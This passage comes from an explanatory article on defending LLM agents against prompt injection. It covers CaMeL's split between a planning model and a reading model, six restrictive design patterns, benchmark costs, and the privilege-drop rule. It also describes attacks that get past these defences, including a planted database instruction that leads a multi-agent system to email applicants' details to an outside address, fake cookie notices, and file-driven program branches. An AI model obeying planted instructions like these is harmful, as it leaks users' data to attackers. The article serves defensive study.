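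Microsoft designs its products assuming that some injections will get past the filters. When Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw, reported that a Microsoft assistant could leak data through image addresses, the company blocked that way of sending data out rather than relying on its filter to recognise every document that might attempt the leak.

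## Separating the plan from untrusted text: CaMeL and six design patterns

Blocking a route out of an application limits the damage when a filter misses a hostile document, but the model that read the document still chooses the application's next step. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that prevents this. One model plans the work without reading outside text, and another reads that text but has no tools.

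### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divided the work between two models in the same way. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the newer system adds a program and an interpreter that checks it. A request passes through three components:

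1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python. The program calls tools and passes results from one step to the next, but the model never reads those results.
2. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email, whenever the program needs something from it. It can return a value but can't call a tool.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags every value. Before each tool call it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

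A tag records where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, though Hardy's capabilities carried the right to use a resource and CaMeL's only give the policy information.

Without CaMeL, a sink receives M(p, c, x), so retrieved content c can affect any part of the command. In CaMeL, the program depends only on the developer's instructions p and the user's request x. Values from c can enter the program, but c can't add steps to it, much as a parameterised query keeps values from becoming commands.

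### Sending Bob a document

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The program has four steps:

| Step | What carries it out | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | A search tool | Tags the notes as untrusted |
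| Extract the address and the document's name | The quarantined model | Records that both came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | A storage tool | Records who may read it |
| Send the document to the address | The email tool | Runs the policy before sending |

If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the privileged model never reads it, so the program contains no step that deletes them. The quarantined model has no tool for deleting anything.

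A cleverer attacker would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would send the document to that address, because the plan is correct and only the address is wrong. In CaMeL, the policy can detect that the address came from untrusted notes, and either refuse to send the document or ask the user to approve the address.

The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the name of a different document. If Bob is also allowed to read that document, a policy that checks only recipients and readers would let the assistant send it.

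### The cost in completed tasks and computation

AgentDojo is a standard set of simulated tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it has 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals, set in an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. In the June 2025 revision of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence.

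CaMeL also takes more computation and time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than filters.

Tests in 2026 found much larger losses in usefulness. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* reran AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands) reran AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. *The Devil is in the Context* used newly generated cases.

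| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | 77% | 84% without a defence |
| AgentDojo, *Kairos* | 40% | 87% without a defence |
| AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| Banking tasks, Garby and colleagues | 38% | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policies switched off |
| New cases, *The Devil is in the Context* | 28% | 90% with PromptArmor, a filter |

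None of the 629 attacks in the SecureClaw test succeeded against CaMeL. In the new cases, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 7.5% against PromptArmor and 17.5% without a defence.

Kairos, SecureClaw and the system by Garby and colleagues compete with CaMeL, so their developers had a reason to emphasise its weaknesses, as its inventors did to emphasise its strengths. The reruns may also have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Its privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool has produced any, so it needs an exact description of the output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack. Peters-Gill and colleagues added format descriptions, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done. A rerun without them would make CaMeL seem less useful than it is.

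But much of the loss is real. The policies account for part of it, since switching them on roughly halved the number of banking tasks that Garby and colleagues' agents completed. (There were only 16 different tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

Planning in advance also lowers CaMeL's success rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Shumailov, ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial equipment tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before it had any data. When a result showed that another step was needed, an ordinary agent could add it, but CaMeL could only follow its program.

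### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is meant for general-purpose assistants. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that such agents can be reliably safe with current models, and recommend building agents that do less. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow it to different degrees:

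| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results. | Which of the permitted actions runs |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A later step combines the answers. | The answer about that one document |
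| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles the second model's output only by reference. | The values that the model without tools returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. CaMeL is an example. | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query, before the model writes the answer. | The query |

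Two of the ten case studies in the paper closely resemble the job-market site and the order chatbot.

### The SQL agent

The agent in the first case answers questions such as how salaries are distributed within a department. It writes SQL to fetch the data and Python to analyse it or draw a chart. After reading the results, it can revise its queries and code until it rates the answer good enough. An attacker may type the question or plant text in the database to steal or destroy data, run code or waste computing power.

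Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start with an agent that has full access to the database and can run any Python code. Their main change is to stop the model from reading the database rows. The model writes the query and a Python program to process the results, so an instruction hidden in a row no longer reaches a model.

On the job-market site, this would have stopped both answer manipulation and multi-step injection, because each depended on a model reading planted text. If a job seeker asked for the best-paid jobs in London, the program would produce a table or chart, and the attacker's advert would be at most one strange row.

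However, the agent can no longer check its own work. If a query for "London" returned nothing because the adverts used "Greater London", the model couldn't discover this and try again. Letting it judge the results would fix this, but planted text could then influence it.

The user's question can still lead the model to write harmful Python, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also run the code in a sandbox that allows only the connections the code needs. They consider a sandbox less important for SQL, which can do less than Python and runs in a database with its own access rights. They reject asking the user to approve every step, because one question can involve many queries.

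None of this would have stopped the attack that used an ordinary sentence to extract every user's contact details. The request would still have reached the model that writes the query, and the sandboxed program would have displayed the result. Only restrictions on the database account or the query itself would have prevented the leak.

### The customer service chatbot

The second case is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about prices, opening hours and assembly, and can also file returns, arrange installations and cancel orders. It draws on the shop's internal documents, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planted text unlikely as long as those documents don't include product reviews. They are more concerned about what customers type.

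A customer might try to return somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by requiring a login before any action, or by restricting the chatbot to that customer's data for the whole session. A stranger might trick a customer into pasting in a hostile prompt that sends the customer's data out through a link or image. Even a message that exposes no data can embarrass the shop if it makes the chatbot say something silly and somebody posts a screenshot.

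The paper considers three designs. The simplest puts a classifier in front of the chatbot to reject messages that aren't about furniture. But the classifier labels each message as a whole, so an attacker can get an unrelated request through by combining it with a question about a sofa. The second Synack tester got past a filter in much the same way.

A stricter design uses the action-selector pattern. The shop prepares a list of requests that a normal customer might make. The application converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares it with the approved requests, and continues only if one is similar enough. An attacker may fool the comparison, but the approved requests should all be safe to carry out. But the chatbot also rejects any reasonable request that nobody put on the list.

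The last design uses context minimisation. If a model has to summarise or format the result, the application first removes the customer's message from the model's prompt, so a hostile message can't make the model add a dangerous link to the answer.

### Fixed actions for a hostile user

CaMeL doesn't address the hostile customer in the same way, because it treats the user's request as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues keep this assumption in their extension of CaMeL. It suits a personal assistant, since users have little to gain by attacking their own mailboxes, but the user of a public chatbot may be the attacker. If a visitor to the job-market site asked for everyone's telephone numbers, the privileged model could write a program to fetch and display them, and there would be no planted text for CaMeL to keep away from the model.

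A policy could still refuse to display the numbers, but the database tool would have to tag each row with its owner so that the policy could compare the owner with the visitor. Row-level security enforces the same rule inside the database, where it also covers requests that don't go through CaMeL.

An action selector fits this problem better than a filter in front of an ordinary mediating model, because the filter can't predict M(x). With an action selector, M(x) must be one of a limited number of actions, whatever x contains, and the developer can examine each action before releasing the chatbot to the public.

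An action selector works best for actions that need no values from the user, such as showing the opening hours. Looking up an order requires an order number, and the order chatbot in Shah's account gave out other customers' addresses through this kind of fixed action. The chatbot had most of an action selector's restrictions, but it didn't check whether the order belonged to the user.

### The privilege-drop rule

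David C repeats the rule that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and it covers hostile users as well as planted text.

If a model has read text from several people, the strict reading is that it may do only what all of them may do. Let Pᵢ be the set of actions that person i may take. After reading text from n people, the model's privileges are

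P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

For a chatbot that reads only the visitor's question, P is what the visitor may do. No wording of the question would get the visitor another user's telephone number. A database role with row-level security can enforce this. The same rule would have protected the order chatbot, provided the shop knew who each customer was.

If the chatbot on the job-market site reads an advert posted by somebody else, it may then do only what both the visitor and the advertiser are allowed to do. That probably includes reading public adverts but not changing the visitor's email address. The multi-step injection would fail, but the chatbot would also have to refuse the visitor's own request to update their profile later in the same conversation. In the Supabase demonstration, an assistant that had read tickets from two customers could have done almost nothing with either customer's data.

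Separating the two models makes the rule less restrictive. The privileged model can keep the visitor's privileges because it reads only the visitor's message. The quarantined model, which reads the stranger's advert, has no privileges. A public chatbot could therefore use CaMeL to defend against planted text, and limit database access to the visitor's own permissions to defend against attacks by the visitor. The quarantined model could still return a false summary of an advert, so the chatbot's answer could be wrong even with both defenses.

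### Attacks that survive the separation

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed them both. The case involved three steps:

- **What went in:** an instruction planted in the database. The user asked only for a summary of the applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.
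- **What the models did:** the orchestrator's program put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to its program.
- **What the backend executed:** the message to Julie, and an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

No privileged model had read the database directly, but the last one received the database's contents as part of a user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered the task completion rate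 by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

No attack in that test succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL added little measurable protection for the strongest models. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt got past every leading model.

Planted text can also influence which part of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't look at the screen, so it writes a program with many branches for situations that might arise. On a set of realistic computer tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still put a fake cookie notice in an advert, and the agent would click it because the program included a step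 for dismissing cookie notices.

A badly written program can give an attacker even more control. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Garby and colleagues found that, with the policies off, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could then control the agent without adding anything to the program.

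Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tags values. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a bank balance is low. If the balance isn't low, the program never changes the value, so the interpreter doesn't tag it as secret, even though "yes" reveals that the balance isn't low. An attacker who can only plant text normally can't get CaMeL to write such a program, but a hostile user might be able to request one. This is another reason not to rely on CaMeL alone for a public chatbot.

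Their own system, LLMbda, tracks these indirect effects, and its guarantee has a computer-checked proof. An agent built on it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. To keep the agent useful, they let its privileged model mark some untrusted data as acceptable before the program runs. Both successful attacks used this exception. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Tracking where the data came from couldn't prevent this, because the user had asked the agent to rely on that file.

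*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a programming language's type system for similar checks. The agent can write code that summarises a secret document, but only the user gets the summary, and the agent gets a placeholder. The type system rejects code before it runs if it would reveal the document to the agent.

All these measurements come from benchmarks and laboratory demonstrations, so they don't show how often the restrictions would frustrate real customers.

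### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. A developer who adds a tool must specify who may use it, with which values and from which sources. If a policy is too loose, an attack gets through, and if it is too strict, the agent stops working or keeps asking the user for approval. Willison shares Supabase's worry that people tire of such requests, and admits that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system.

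CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes some policies easier to apply by checking the program before it calls any tool. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT finds the problem in the program beforehand and has the model repair it. It can also draft rules from ordinary language, but if a rule misstates what the team intended, CaMeLoT would still approve the wrong program.

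Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026) used models to write the policies. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, one model drafted rules from an agent's instructions and policy documents while another criticised them. On a set of medical tasks, the resulting policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded ones.

Policies that a model writes in a single attempt are much less reliable. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested this approach as a baseline, and 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were wrong. Some passed every syntax check but contained no active rule against the forbidden action. Of the policies that needed to check who owned a record, 60% left out that check, which the order chatbot also lacked.
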